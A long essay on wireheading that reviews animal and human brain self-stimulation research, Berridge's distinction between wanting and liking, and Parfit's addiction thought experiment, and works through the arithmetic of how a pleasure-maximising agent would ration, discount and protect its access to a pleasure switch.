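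Mice drink more during some kinds of stimulation that they seek out. In *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode and Potentiate Sucrose's Palatability*, Garcia, Coss and colleagues (2021) used a laser to stimulate cells in the lateral hypothalamus that mice will also stimulate for themselves. This made the mice lick, and those that stimulated themselves more also licked more in response to the laser. When the mice could choose between water, a weak sugar solution and a strong one, the laser consistently made them drink more of the strong solution. It also made mice drink more of a bitter quinine solution, but only if they were thirsty.

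Another group of cells in the same region affects how hard mice will work for water. In *Activation of a lateral hypothalamic-ventral tegmental circuit gates motivation*, Schiffino, Siemian and colleagues (2019) required mice to make more presses for each successive portion. Portion number *n* required 5*e*^(0.2*n*) − 5 presses, or about 1 for the first, 32 for the tenth and 268 for the twentieth. The mice had unlimited water in their home cages, yet they worked harder for it when the researchers stimulated these cells.

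Neither group of cells detects a shortage of water, so these results do not contradict those of Allen and Leib. They suggest that the brain has more than one way of making an animal drink. If a mouse already has all the water it needs, relief from thirst poorly explains why it would press 30 times for more, unless the stimulation itself makes it thirsty. Pleasure or a pull could still explain the pressing.

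### How rewarding is the end of a need?

If animals ate and drank only for relief, it should not matter how the food or water reached them. Berridge reviews several experiments in which it mattered a lot. In some, rats did not learn to press a bar that sent nutrients through a tube straight into their stomachs. They learned when each delivery came with a taste of saccharin, although saccharin alone was not enough. Other experimenters got rats to work for nutrients without the taste, but the rats earned only about 30 per cent of the calories they would normally eat.

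Hungry rats also walked slowly to a place where they expected milk to be delivered into their stomachs, but ran to a place where they could drink it. In another experiment, dogs that received their daily calories through a vein kept eating their normal meals and became obese.

Berridge concludes that ending a need is a surprisingly weak reward on its own. In his view, hunger and thirst mainly make food and water more attractive. This fits his evidence that rats do not usually drink more when they return to a place where they have been thirsty, but that a signal that water is coming makes a thirsty rat rush about as though searching for it.

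Most of this evidence concerns food, and it is hard to apply to the thirsty mice. Nutrients in the stomach may reduce hunger slowly, and animals learn poorly when a reward comes long after the action that earned it. An animal might therefore fail to learn an action that relieves its hunger even if it wanted the relief. Allen's mice, by contrast, could stop the signal immediately by pressing a lever.

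The experiments with places do not rule out relief either. A waiting room may remind a man of toothache without making his tooth hurt, so he has no reason to take a painkiller there. The tube experiments show that taste adds a great deal to the reward of satisfying a need. It could do so by adding pleasure, strengthening an urge, or signalling immediately that relief is coming.

### Animals without dopamine

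Removing dopamine tests whether pleasure and discomfort are enough to make an animal eat or drink. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains and then put sweet liquid in their mouths. The rats made the same licking movements as normal rats, which Berridge treats as signs of enjoyment, but they no longer showed any desire to eat.

*Dopamine-Deficient Mice Are Severely Hypoactive, Adipsic, and Aphagic* (Zhou and Palmiter, 1995) describes mice genetically engineered so that their dopamine cells could not make dopamine. The mice seemed normal at birth, but after a few weeks they moved very little and stopped eating and drinking. They died unless the researchers treated them with L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine. Within minutes of an injection, they became active and ate. *Reward without Dopamine* (Cannon and Palmiter, 2003) later showed that such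 mice still preferred sugar water to plain water when they did drink.

If the untreated mice suffered from thirst and could enjoy a drink, both the pleasure account and the relief account imply that they had a strong reason to drink. They did not drink, so getting a mouse to the water must require some further process that depends on dopamine.

This does not show that the mouse has a goal other than pleasure or relief. The mice without dopamine hardly moved, and they may have had trouble starting any action. A man who cannot get out of bed may still long for a glass of water. If an injection gets him on his feet, we would not conclude that he drinks for some reason other than thirst. The preference for sugar shows that the mice could still tell the drinks apart and favour one, but not whether they felt thirsty between drinks, or whether the missing dopamine had removed a pull towards water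 or only the ability to act on a feeling.

Drugs that increase dopamine signals can reduce drinking too. In *Drugs of abuse hijack a mesolimbic pathway that processes homeostatic need*, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that mice ate and drank less after repeated doses of cocaine or morphine. They traced part of the effect to cells in the nucleus accumbens, an area that receives dopamine and responds to food and water as well as drugs. Amphetamine also reduced drinking in Mogenson's thirsty rats.

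Cocaine and morphine seem to have changed how the mice's brains responded to food and water, whereas an animal pressing a lever has less time to drink. The drugged mice may have enjoyed water less, felt less discomfort from thirst or had a weaker urge to drink, and we can't tell which from the amount they drank.

### The rats that supposedly died of thirst

A popular story combines several of these experiments. In *Atomic Habits* (2018), a best-selling self-help book, James Clear writes that Olds and Milner used electrodes in 1954 to block the release of dopamine in rats. He says the rats stopped wanting anything and died of thirst within a few days.

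Olds and Milner did almost the opposite. They gave rats an electric current that the animals would work for, and they did not report that any rats died of thirst. They also could not have set out to block dopamine, because scientists did not recognise it as a chemical messenger in its own right until the late 1950s.

The loss of desire in Clear's story matches the later experiments on rats and mice without dopamine. He then describes such rats enjoying drops of sugar, which sounds like Berridge's work. The electrodes come from Olds and Milner, and the idea that rats with electrodes died may come partly from the rats that starved at the lever in 1965.

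The mistake matters here because the two kinds of animal neglected their needs for different reasons. The starving rats missed meals because they were so eager for the current, while the mice without dopamine pursued almost nothing, even though nothing distracted them. Only the rats' behaviour shows what an animal will give up for a switch.

### Is thirst a hedonic goal?

The evidence for relief is the most direct. Mice will work to stop the signal that makes them drink, and the signal dies down as they drink. Enjoyment probably contributes too, since taste makes so much difference. It is harder to say how much of the drinking comes from a pull separate from both. The best evidence for one is the mice that drank without avoiding the light, but there were few of them and they may have enjoyed the water. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes the effect of thirst on behaviour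 as still difficult to fit into a single account.

Psychological hedonism is a claim about people, but we can ask whether a similar claim holds for mice. If a mouse drinks to end its discomfort, its drinking is consistent with that claim, because relief is a hedonic goal. A mouse that left the switch to drink would then be acting as a hedonist should, because the switch gives it pleasure but leaves it thirsty. By drinking and then returning to the switch, it can have the pleasure without the thirst.

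To test such a mouse, we would have to give it a second switch that removed the discomfort of thirst without supplying water. A mouse that wanted only to feel better could use both switches and feel content until it died of dehydration. If it still went to drink, and the water gave it no extra pleasure, it would be pursuing something other than its own feelings. The experiments so far cannot test this, because silencing the thirst cells may remove the urge to drink along with the discomfort.

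A pull toward water without feeling would be a counterexample to hedonism, because the mouse would pursue water even when drinking made it feel no better. A hedonist might reply that such a pull is not a desire, and that the mouse doesn't want the water, just as a man with hay fever doesn't want to sneeze. This reply is more convincing for a fixed reflex than for the behaviour of a mouse that learns which lever brings water and presses it dozens of times.

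The relief account also depends on the mouse feeling something. Pressing a lever to stop a nerve signal is good evidence that the signal is unwelcome, but it might not hurt. Berridge cites an experiment in which cocaine users worked for doses too weak to have any effect they noticed, so even people can pursue a reward without reporting any pleasure from it. If mice can work to end a signal they do not feel, what looks like relief is no more hedonic than the pull.

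## Does the switch give pleasure or only the urge to press it?

A rat that presses a lever 2,000 times an hour has a strong urge to press it. It may also enjoy pressing it, and most neuroscientists in the 1980s would have said that it did. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have since argued that separate brain processes produce the urge, which they call wanting, and the enjoyment, which they call liking. If the lever produces only wanting, a wirehead could spend its life pressing for something it hardly enjoys.

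People mostly want what they enjoy, so wanting and enjoying are easy to confuse. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Are wireheads happy?*, gives two everyday cases in which they differ. He seldom thinks about Pringles, but eating one makes him much more motivated to eat another, without changing his opinion of the taste. He also loved writing a novel, but never got past the second chapter because he couldn't make himself sit down and start.

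Wanting in this sense is like the tug a former smoker feels when someone lights a cigarette, which he may feel despite having decided not to smoke. It differs from a considered desire, such as a wish to learn Italian. Berridge often puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks because he means processes that an experimenter can detect from outside and that may occur with or without a conscious feeling.

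### Reading a rat's face

Counting lever presses cannot show whether an animal has stopped enjoying a reward or has only lost the urge to work for it. According to Berridge, the best evidence for the older view that dopamine carries pleasure came from Roy Wise, who pointed out that animals on dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stop working for a reward, just as they do when the reward stops coming. Wise inferred that the drugs had made the reward no longer pleasurable, but the animals might have lost only the urge to work.

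Berridge, who at first believed Wise, needed a measure of enjoyment that did not depend on effort. He used facial reactions, as parents do when they give a baby a new food. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes, and gape and shake their heads at bitter ones. Apes, monkeys and rats make some of the same faces.

Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, describe a recent version of the test. They ran a millilitre of weak sugar solution through a tube into a rat's mouth over one minute, using a mirror to film its face from below. They then scored the film frame by frame, counting rhythmic tongue movements and paw licking as signs of liking. They counted gapes, headshakes and chin rubs as signs of disgust. The sugar arrives whatever the rat does, so a rat with no urge to seek food can still score high for liking.

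The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux would not accept the face test as a measure of pleasure. He holds that an emotion is always a conscious feeling and that the best evidence for one is what a person says. Berridge replies that nobody can be certain of another adult's feelings either, and that people often misreport their own. This is a good reason not to demand certainty about rats, but it does not show that the process that makes a rat lick its lips also produces a feeling of pleasure, which is what a hedonist cares about. The test can still show that what makes rats lick their lips at sugar differs from what makes them seek it out.

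### Dopamine and the urge

Berridge and his colleagues expected rats to show less liking for sugar when drugs blocked their dopamine, but the rats' facial reactions to it did not change. Those reactions also stayed the same in the rats mentioned earlier, which had lost nearly all their dopamine and no longer tried to eat.

The facial reactions of the rats without dopamine could still become more or less favourable as the value of a taste changed. This counts against the idea that the faces were fixed reflexes, like a knee jerk, that would survive almost any damage. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports changes in both directions. After the rats learned to avoid a sweet taste, they gaped at it instead of licking their lips. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their liking for another sweet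 taste.

When the researchers instead raised dopamine by stimulating the dopamine system with an electrode, rats became intensely eager to eat, but their liking for the food again did not change. This is close to what happens at the lever, where the strongest self-stimulation comes from electrodes in or near the same system.

However, the face test only shows whether sugar tastes better while the current is on, not whether the current itself feels good. A man listening to his favourite song may be very happy without his soup tasting any better. The electrode experiment therefore removes a reason to think the current gives pleasure, the belief that dopamine carries pleasure, but it doesn't prove that the current gives none.

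People can help answer this question because they can rate their feelings. Berridge reports that L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, does not increase the pleasure that ordinary people report. In other studies, drugs that block dopamine reduced how much people wanted a food or drug without changing how much they said they liked it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them.

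Some treatments for Parkinson's disease have the reverse effect. At least 15 per cent of patients who take newer drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors develop compulsions to gamble, shop, have sex or pursue a hobby, especially at high doses. According to Berridge, the patients do not seem to enjoy these activities any more than before, and the compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce or stop the drug.

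People can even work for a drug without knowing it. The cocaine users mentioned earlier, whose doses were too weak to notice, also had a button that gave only salt water. According to Robinson and Berridge, they often insisted that they had tried the two buttons equally, when they had pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users likewise worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they mistook for a placebo. If a rat's lever worked like this, the rat could not tell us why it was pressing, even if it could talk.

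Not everyone accepts that pleasure is separate from the urge. Robinson and Berridge quote Nora Volkow and her colleagues, who wrote in 2016 that weaker dopamine signals dull the brain's sensitivity to pleasure. A different objection comes from a brain-scanning study in which people dependent on heroin became euphoric after an injection, though the scan detected no rise in dopamine. That result fits the claim that pleasure does not need dopamine, but fits less well with Robinson and Berridge's theory that drugs cause addiction by making the dopamine system over-reactive.

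Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that the scans are not sensitive enough. Dopamine may have to rise fivefold to change the reading by 10 per cent, and studies of healthy people given a fentanyl-like drug, and of former opioid users given morphine, did find a rise. But if the scans can miss so much dopamine, the euphoric heroin users may have had a surge that went undetected, so their case no longer shows that people can feel euphoria without one. The rats' facial reactions and the patients' responses to milkshakes are better evidence for that.

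### Where liking comes from

Liking seems to depend more on opioids, a family of chemicals that includes morphine and similar substances that the brain makes. Researchers inject a tiny amount of an opioid drug into one spot in a rat's brain and see whether the rat shows more liking for sugar. If it does, they call the spot a hedonic hotspot, but most spots don't have this effect.

One hotspot lies in the rear half of the ventral pallidum, a structure near the base of the forebrain. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, the hotspot has a volume of roughly 0.8 cubic millimetres, and the same drug in the front half makes rats like sugar less. Urstadt and Berridge (2020), in *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus*, note that rats that lose cells in the rear half react to sugar with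 disgust, as though it were bitter.

Researchers have found other hotspots in the nucleus accumbens, the brainstem and two parts of the cortex. Murata and Berridge recently found another in the olfactory tubercle, at the bottom of the forebrain. They tested an opioid and two drugs that act on other receptors. All three increased liking when injected towards the front and inner side of the tubercle. None did when injected a short distance further out, where the opioid slightly reduced liking.

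The drugs made a pleasant taste more pleasant, but the rats made no liking faces in the minutes between the injection and the sugar. A switch wired to such a spot might therefore only amplify pleasure that is already there. It could turn a 5-hedon bath into a 10-hedon bath but do nothing for a person sitting in an empty room. However, liking faces are reactions to taste, so a rat with nothing in its mouth might feel blissful without showing it.

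Opioids affect pleasure in people too. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* (Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger, 2018), volunteers took naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors. The drug reduced their pleasure in erotic pictures more than in symbols of a reward such as money. It also reduced activity in the brain's reward areas when the pictures appeared, but not while the volunteers waited for them, as we would expect if opioids contribute more to enjoying a reward than to looking forward to it.

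Whether a switch produces wanting, liking or both could depend on where the electrode or optical fibre sits. Hotspots are small and lie inside larger circuits that produce wanting, so a current strong enough to affect a hotspot would probably affect the circuits around it too. Murata and Berridge found a hotspot in part of the tubercle, and they mention that rats will also inject themselves with addictive drugs there. A switch in that spot might give a rat pleasure as well as the urge to press it.

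### Mice that work for the light and run from it

In *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens*, Cole, Robinson and Berridge (2018) gave mice a light-controlled switch in an area that contains one of these hotspots. They made either D1 or D2 cells sensitive to light. These cells carry different dopamine receptors, and many earlier studies had linked D1 cells to seeking rewards and D2 cells to avoidance.

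The mice had two empty metal spouts, one that turned on the laser for a second when touched and one that only played a sound. The nine D1 mice averaged more than 500 touches of the laser spout in half an hour, compared with about ten by control mice without light-sensitive cells. A few mice account for much of that average. Some exceeded 2,000 touches in a session, and the median was far lower. The nine D2 mice averaged about 60.

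The researchers moved the laser spout twice during the nine days to see whether the mice were only repeating a movement. The D1 mice went to the new place almost at once, and the D2 mice followed more slowly. On the tenth day the spout no longer turned on the laser, and the D1 mice touched it only about a tenth as often as the day before, so they were evidently seeking the stimulation itself.

The same mice then explored a box where moving about in one corner turned on the laser. D1 mice spent extra time in that corner. D2 mice ignored it at first, but by the third day seven of the nine were avoiding it or leaving quickly. These mice again worked for the laser when the researchers put them back with the spouts.

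If pressing measured pleasure, the stimulation must have been pleasant at the spout and unpleasant in the corner. That is possible, because mice in the corner often got two to four seconds of light in a row instead of one, and a tickle can become unbearable if it goes on. Cole and colleagues also suggest that it mattered whether the mouse controlled each burst. They describe their results as evidence of motivation and did not measure liking, so even the D1 mice's 500 touches don't show how the light felt.

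Experience can also change what stimulation makes an animal do. Urstadt and Berridge used light to stimulate the middle part of the hypothalamus in rats. At first this made the rats eat a great deal, and they worked only a little to turn it on. After three days of repeated stimulation while hungry and with food nearby, the rats stimulated themselves more and ate less. It is not obvious why a simple pleasure button would make a rat eat, or why that effect would weaken after a few days. An urge that attaches to whatever the rat has learned to pursue fits these results better, though the rats' enjoyment may have changed as well.

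### What patients did and said

From 1950 the psychiatrist Robert Heath and his colleagues at Tulane University put electrodes into the brains of dozens of patients, many of them with schizophrenia. *Intracranial Self-Stimulation in Man* (Bishop, Elder and Heath, 1963) reports that one such patient, given a lever like the rats', would press it to send current to some places in his brain. Unlike rats, patients can describe how pressing feels, and the descriptions Heath's patients gave did not always match how much they pressed.

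Heath described two other patients in a separate article the same year. A man with narcolepsy preferred a button that stimulated his septal area. He said it felt as though he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one, and the frustration made him nervous. A man with epilepsy had buttons for many sites, and the one he pressed most often stimulated his thalamus, though it was not the most pleasant and made him irritable. He said it brought him close to remembering something, and he kept pressing to try to recall the memory.

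An observer who only counted presses would have concluded that the irritating button gave the man the most pleasure. His explanation shows that a person can press a button for something other than pleasure or the next press, in this case a memory.

Other patients reported better feelings. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, Heath wrote in 1964 that septal stimulation had sexually aroused 54 patients to varying degrees, though none had an orgasm. Doctors also stimulated the septal area to treat severe pain. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* describes one surgeon's 19 patients, 12 of whom got partial relief. Weak current eased the pain, and stronger current brought well-being and relaxation. But another researcher's patients felt flushing and nausea, and only one in a group of six got satisfactory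 relief.

Heath's most famous patient is B-19, a young man he described in 1972. B-19 reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, and when the staff took the device away he protested, "pleading to self-stimulate just a few more times". He pressed as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session. Berridge doubts that B-19 felt much pleasure. Heath and his colleague Charles Moan described him as almost overwhelmed by euphoria, but they had a reason to want the current to be pleasant, because they were using it to try to change his sexual orientation from homosexual to heterosexual. As part of this attempt, they arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute. Alan Baumeister, who published a history of the Tulane programme in 2000, judged the experiments dubious even by the standards of their own time.

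*Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, which she could heighten by turning up the current, though she did not reach orgasm. Eventually she was stimulating herself all day and neglecting her family and hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back.

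This woman did feel pleasure, so her switch didn't produce only wanting. But she seems to have pursued the current out of proportion to whatever she got from it. She continued through attacks of anxiety and a racing heart, and she probably wouldn't have asked her family to take the device away if she had thought the pleasure was worth it. She also went through periods of drinking far too much water, contrary to the story of the wirehead who forgets to drink.

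Modern patients give the clearest reports of enjoyment. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* describes two people who received current in the amygdala, an area involved in emotion. One laughed and said that he "could do this all day" while he seemed to float over scenes from his childhood. The other said that he felt some euphoria and was "practically normal". Because the researchers chose the voltage, the evidence of pleasure came from what the patients said rather than from their pressing a switch. However, the first man's pleasure came with vivid scenes and was hard to separate from longing, since at other settings he longed to enter a green landscape that he could see but not reach.

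Electric current can therefore give people pleasure, at least briefly and in some parts of the brain. The patients also show that heavy use of a switch is a poor guide to how much pleasure it gives, and heavy use is the only evidence we have from most of the rats.

### What the rat no longer shows

If the lever mainly produces wanting rather than pleasure, Smart was not justified in inferring from the rats that his electrode operator would enjoy himself. Alexander warns that a person might go to the trouble of finding a black-market surgeon and end up no happier, but very keen to keep the current running.

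Suppose that the switch gives the man with the roses only 2 hedons an hour, instead of 100, along with an overwhelming urge to stay. If he leaves his garden, where he gets 5, he gives up the more pleasant activity for the less pleasant one. His choice therefore doesn't show that he gardened for pleasure all along, as a psychological hedonist might claim. It would count against psychological hedonism, unless he wrongly expected more pleasure at the switch or the urge that kept him there was not really a desire.

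Alexander thinks this also causes trouble for economics. Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, so they might say that a man who works late to buy a phone cares more about the phone than about his family. If wanting and liking can differ, he may enjoy his family more but still want the phone more. One reader of the essay objected that Alexander had used "utility" to mean both happiness and whatever a person's choices maximise, and Alexander accepted the criticism. The distinction does not affect the mathematics of choice, but it means that people's choices alone do not show how happy they are.

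### Parfit's addictive drug

Someone might reply that the missing pleasure doesn't matter, because the wirehead intensely wants the current and gets it whenever it presses the switch, and perhaps a good life consists in getting what one wants. The philosopher Derek Parfit tested this idea with an imaginary drug in Appendix I of *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Parfit offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire itself nor the injection is pleasant or painful. The desire would become very painful if you went an hour without an injection, but Parfit promises you a lifetime's supply, so you can satisfy it at once. You spend the rest of each day as you do now.

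Parfit is arguing against what he calls a summative theory, on which fulfilled desires make a life go better, unfulfilled desires make it go worse, and stronger desires count for more. Suppose that each morning's desire for the drug has a strength of 10 and is fulfilled. Over 40 years, or about 14,600 mornings, these desires add about 146,000 to the total. You would also have an unfulfilled wish to be free of the drug, but even if it counted a thousand times as much as one morning's craving, it would subtract only 10,000. The theory therefore implies that Parfit would benefit you greatly by making you an addict.

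Hardly anyone would agree. Parfit thinks a better theory of this kind would consider a person's preferences about whole lives, or large parts of them, instead of adding up individual desires. You would prefer a life without the addiction, and on this view that preference determines which life is better for you, however many injections you go on to want.

A wirehead whose switch produces only wanting is much like Parfit's addict, except that its desire returns every second or two instead of every morning. On the summative theory, a rat at a fast lever might have one of the best lives any animal has ever had. A defender of the theory can avoid this conclusion by denying that wanting in Berridge's sense is a desire, since it can conflict with everything a person has decided. But then the rat's pressing is not evidence of what it desires, so it can't support the claim that the rat is getting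 what it desires.

### Stipulating real pleasure

A philosopher can stipulate that the switch gives real pleasure. Smart asked whether we should welcome a world of contented electrode operators, and that question doesn't depend on whether any surgeon could produce one. The amygdala patients make the stipulation a little easier to believe, but they were happy for only a few minutes in a clinic, whereas Smart imagined evenings of contentment.

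The thought experiment gets part of its force from the rats that crossed electrified grids or missed their meals, because they seem to show what happens to any creature that meets unlimited pleasure. If the rats were responding mostly to an urge, their behaviour is weak evidence about a switch that gives 100 real hedons an hour. The philosopher must then argue on other grounds that an agent would give up food or friends for such a switch.

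Perhaps no one would keep pressing a switch that gave pleasure without adding any urge to press it. The rats without dopamine seemed to like sugar but never went to get it. A person with such a switch might enjoy every minute and still have to remind himself to press it, as Alexander failed to do with his novel. If he kept returning to it, he would be acting on a judgement that the pleasure was worth having, and none of the rat experiments tested for such a judgement.

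## What would an agent that maximised pleasure do with the switch?

If the switch gives real pleasure, an agent that wants as much pleasure as possible over its whole life would protect its ability to keep using it. People often imagine such an agent pressing the switch until it collapses. Cannon describes a human version who neglects his friends and family and uses up the resources that kept his switch running. If he is still alive by then, he tries to kill himself to escape the pain of withdrawal. He has had a lot of pleasure, but far less than he could have had by looking after himself and his supply.

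At a steady level of pleasure, the total is the level multiplied by the time it lasts, so an hour at 100 hedons an hour is worth the same as 20 hours at 5. Jeremy Bentham gave a longer list of things to measure in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). For one person, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. To judge an act, Bentham adds its fecundity, the chance that more pleasure will follow, and its purity, the chance that pain won't follow. If the act affects several people, he also counts how many, which he calls extent. The pleasure of Cannon's wirehead is intense, but it is brief and likely to be followed by pain.

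### The thirsty mouse

Imagine a mouse that can plan. It gets 100 hedons an hour at the lever and none while it is drinking, eating or sleeping. The hedons, lifespans and risks in this example and those that follow are invented. If the mouse presses nonstop, it dies of thirst after 72 hours with a total of 7,200 hedons. If it takes four hours off each day to drink, eat and sleep, it can press for the other 20 and live for 700 days, for a total of 20 × 100 × 700 = 1,400,000 hedons, nearly 200 times as many.

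This result does not depend much on the exact numbers. When the first mouse dies, the one that drinks is only 1,200 hedons behind, and it catches up before the end of the fourth day. A mouse would do better to drink as long as looking after itself left more than about six minutes a day for the lever. We have also ignored the discomfort of thirst, which would give the mouse another reason to drink.

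Drinking gives this mouse no pleasure, so the value of drinking lies entirely in what Bentham called fecundity, the tendency to lead to further pleasures. He noted that fecundity is strictly a property of the act that produces a pleasure, not of the pleasure itself, so even an act that gives no pleasure can be worth doing for the pleasures it makes possible. Smart's evening operator may not need his pleasure to lead to others, but he can repeat it only if he is alive and the current is on, so the fecundity of chores such as drinking water and paying the electricity bill matters a great deal.

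The mouse could do better still if drinking also turned on the current. Argonov (2014), in *The Pleasure Principle as a Tool for Scientific Forecasting of Human Self-Evolution*, suggests something similar for people, a wearable machine that recognises what its owner is doing and stimulates pleasure during activities such as exercising or studying for an exam. If the mouse had such a device and it also worked during sleep, the mouse would get 100 hedons an hour for all 700 days of its life, a total of 1,680,000. A visitor to the laboratory might not realise that this mouse was a wirehead, because it would eat, drink and sleep like any other healthy mouse.

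### If the pleasure wears off

These sums are correct only if the lever gives as much pleasure on the last day as on the first. Tolerance, the weakening of an effect with repeated use, would reduce the total. If the pleasure fell by 1 per cent a day, the mouse that drinks would get about 200,000 hedons over 700 days instead of 1,400,000, which is still far more than it could get in three days.

Tolerance affects how the agent spends its day more if the pleasure recovers with rest. Suppose that pressing the switch around the clock reduces the agent's pleasure to 30 hedons an hour, while pressing it for eight hours a day keeps the pleasure at 100. Constant pressing gives 24 × 30 = 720 hedons a day, and eight hours of pressing gives 8 × 100 = 800. A maximiser would therefore stay away from the switch for 16 hours a day, and if the garden gave it even 1 hedon an hour, it would spend some of that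 time gardening.

If the brain could produce only a fixed amount of this pleasure in a lifetime, spreading it out would gain nothing. A mouse limited to 7,200 hedons would get them all in three days of pressing, and it would have no reason to stop to drink unless living longer would bring it some other pleasure. The rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for months, which is evidence against a small fixed limit, but only if their pressing was a sign of pleasure.

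### How impatient would the mouse have to be?

The mouse that plans for 700 days cares as much about its last day as about today. Bentham included nearness among his measures, which allows for an agent that cares less about pleasures the longer it has to wait for them. The discount rate measures how quickly this concern falls. With continuous discounting at a rate of *r* a day, a hedon *t* days away counts for *e*^(−*rt*) of a hedon now.

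To keep the calculation simple, we can spread each day's pressing evenly over the day. The mouse that never stops then gets 2,400 hedons a day for three days, and the mouse that drinks gets 2,000 a day for 700 days. Their discounted totals are

pressing to death: 2,400 × (1 − *e*^(−3*r*)) / *r*

stopping to drink: 2,000 × (1 − *e*^(−700*r*)) / *r*

For a mouse that is at all impatient, day 700 is so far off that the last bracket is almost exactly 1. Pressing to death is therefore the better choice when 2,400 × (1 − *e*^(−3*r*)) is more than 2,000. For that, *e*^(−3*r*) must be less than 1/6, so *r* must be greater than ln 6 / 3, or about 0.6 a day. At that rate, the mouse's concern for a future pleasure halves with about every 28 hours of delay.

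| Discount rate per day | Time for concern to halve | Pressing to death | Stopping to drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 7,200 | 1,400,000 |
| 0.01 | 69 days | about 7,090 | about 199,800 |
| 0.1 | 7 days | about 6,220 | about 20,000 |
| 0.6 | 28 hours | about 3,340 | about 3,330 |
| 1 | 17 hours | about 2,280 | about 2,000 |

So a mouse that cares half as much about next week as about today should still stop to drink. The threshold depends on how long the chores take. If they took 12 hours a day instead of four, pressing the switch until it died would be the better choice for any mouse whose concern for the future halved in less than three days.

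Real animals seem much more impatient than this. According to *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, animals from guppies to apes typically behave in choice tests as if a reward lost half its value in one to five seconds. In *Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails*, rats could press one lever for an immediate reward or another for a delayed one. They strongly preferred the delayed reward when the wait was short, but chose the two equally often when the wait reached eight seconds. If a mouse's concern for the future kept halving every few seconds, it would press the switch until it died.

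The curve that the researchers fitted to the rats' choices, however, is hyperbolic, so value drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A reward *D* seconds away is worth 1 / (1 + 0.081*D*) of its immediate value. It loses half its value in about 12 seconds and half of the remainder in another 25. If we apply this curve to the mouse's two policies, stopping to drink comes out nearly 30 per cent ahead, because the hundreds of later days still count for a little each, and this adds up. This extends the curve far beyond the data, since the rats never had to wait more than 16 seconds, but it shows that an animal can be very impatient about the next minute and still have reason to stay alive.

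The choice tests may also misrepresent how animals value the future. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, gave four rhesus monkeys a standard choice between rewards at different delays, mixed with a computer game in which they decided when to leave one patch of food for another. The monkeys were much more patient in the foraging game. Their impatience in the standard test predicted their foraging poorly, and they were not reliably more patient in one task on days when they were more patient in the other. The mouse's decision to leave the lever for water looks more like leaving a patch, so the foraging result is probably the better guide.

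Animals may seem impatient in the standard test partly because they misjudge time. Experimenters usually add a pause after the smaller, quicker reward so that every trial takes equally long. According to *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, animals may underestimate this pause, and they seem less impatient when a signal makes it more obvious. A mouse that paid too little attention to what comes after a reward might stay at the lever too long because it misjudged its options, even if it didn't discount future rewards.

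The monkeys in the study of sequences preferred rewards that increased over time to rewards that decreased, even though they showed the usual impatience in standard tests. No ordinary discount rate can produce this preference, so we should be careful about treating an animal's concern for the future as a single number.

The most extreme case is an agent that cares only about its pleasure now. It compares 100 hedons an hour at the lever with none at the water spout and stays at the lever. It makes the same choice every time until it dies, and it never gets less of what it wants. Argonov attributes this behaviour to the simplest organisms, whose planning time is zero, and thinks that people plan over nearly a whole lifetime.

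A person who can plan might still ask why he should give up pleasure today for the man who will be using his switch in 20 years. We could tell him that he will regret his choice, but it is the later man who will feel the regret. A calculation of lifetime pleasure won't persuade him, because it shows what he should do only if his later pleasures matter to him now.

### Guarding the supply

Suppose that a person's pleasure has reached its ceiling, and the switch cannot make it more intense. The only way to increase the total is then to make the pleasure last. Bentham says that when people value an estate, they consider how long the owner will have it, how certain he is to get it and how soon. They ignore how intensely he will enjoy it, because that depends on what he does with it. The person at the switch can ignore intensity too, because it is always the same.

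If the owner has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing the switch for good, he can expect to have it for about 100 years, assuming he does not die first. If he reduces the risk to 0.1 per cent, perhaps by repairing the power station, training a second surgeon or moving away from a flood plain, he can expect to have it for about 1,000 years. His pleasure would be no more intense, but he could expect ten times as much of it in total.

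Even if guarding gave the owner no pleasure, he would come out ahead as long as it took less than 90 per cent of his time. If it took half of every day, he would still get the equivalent of 500 years at the switch instead of 100. He might instead do all the work at the start. If he spent ten years building without touching the switch, at the old risk of 1 per cent a year, he would have about a 90 per cent chance of reaching the safer period, and so an expected 900 years of pleasure.

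Discounting the future makes him less careful. At 3 per cent a year, the two supplies are worth about 25 and 32 years of present pleasure, so he would spend at most about a fifth of his time on guard duty. He may also find it hard to enjoy himself while worrying about the power station. Smart observes that a man whose mind is on his work, or on an urgent appointment, gets little enjoyment from a physical sensation, however intense. If this applies to the switch, the owner should worry about the power station and press the switch at different times.

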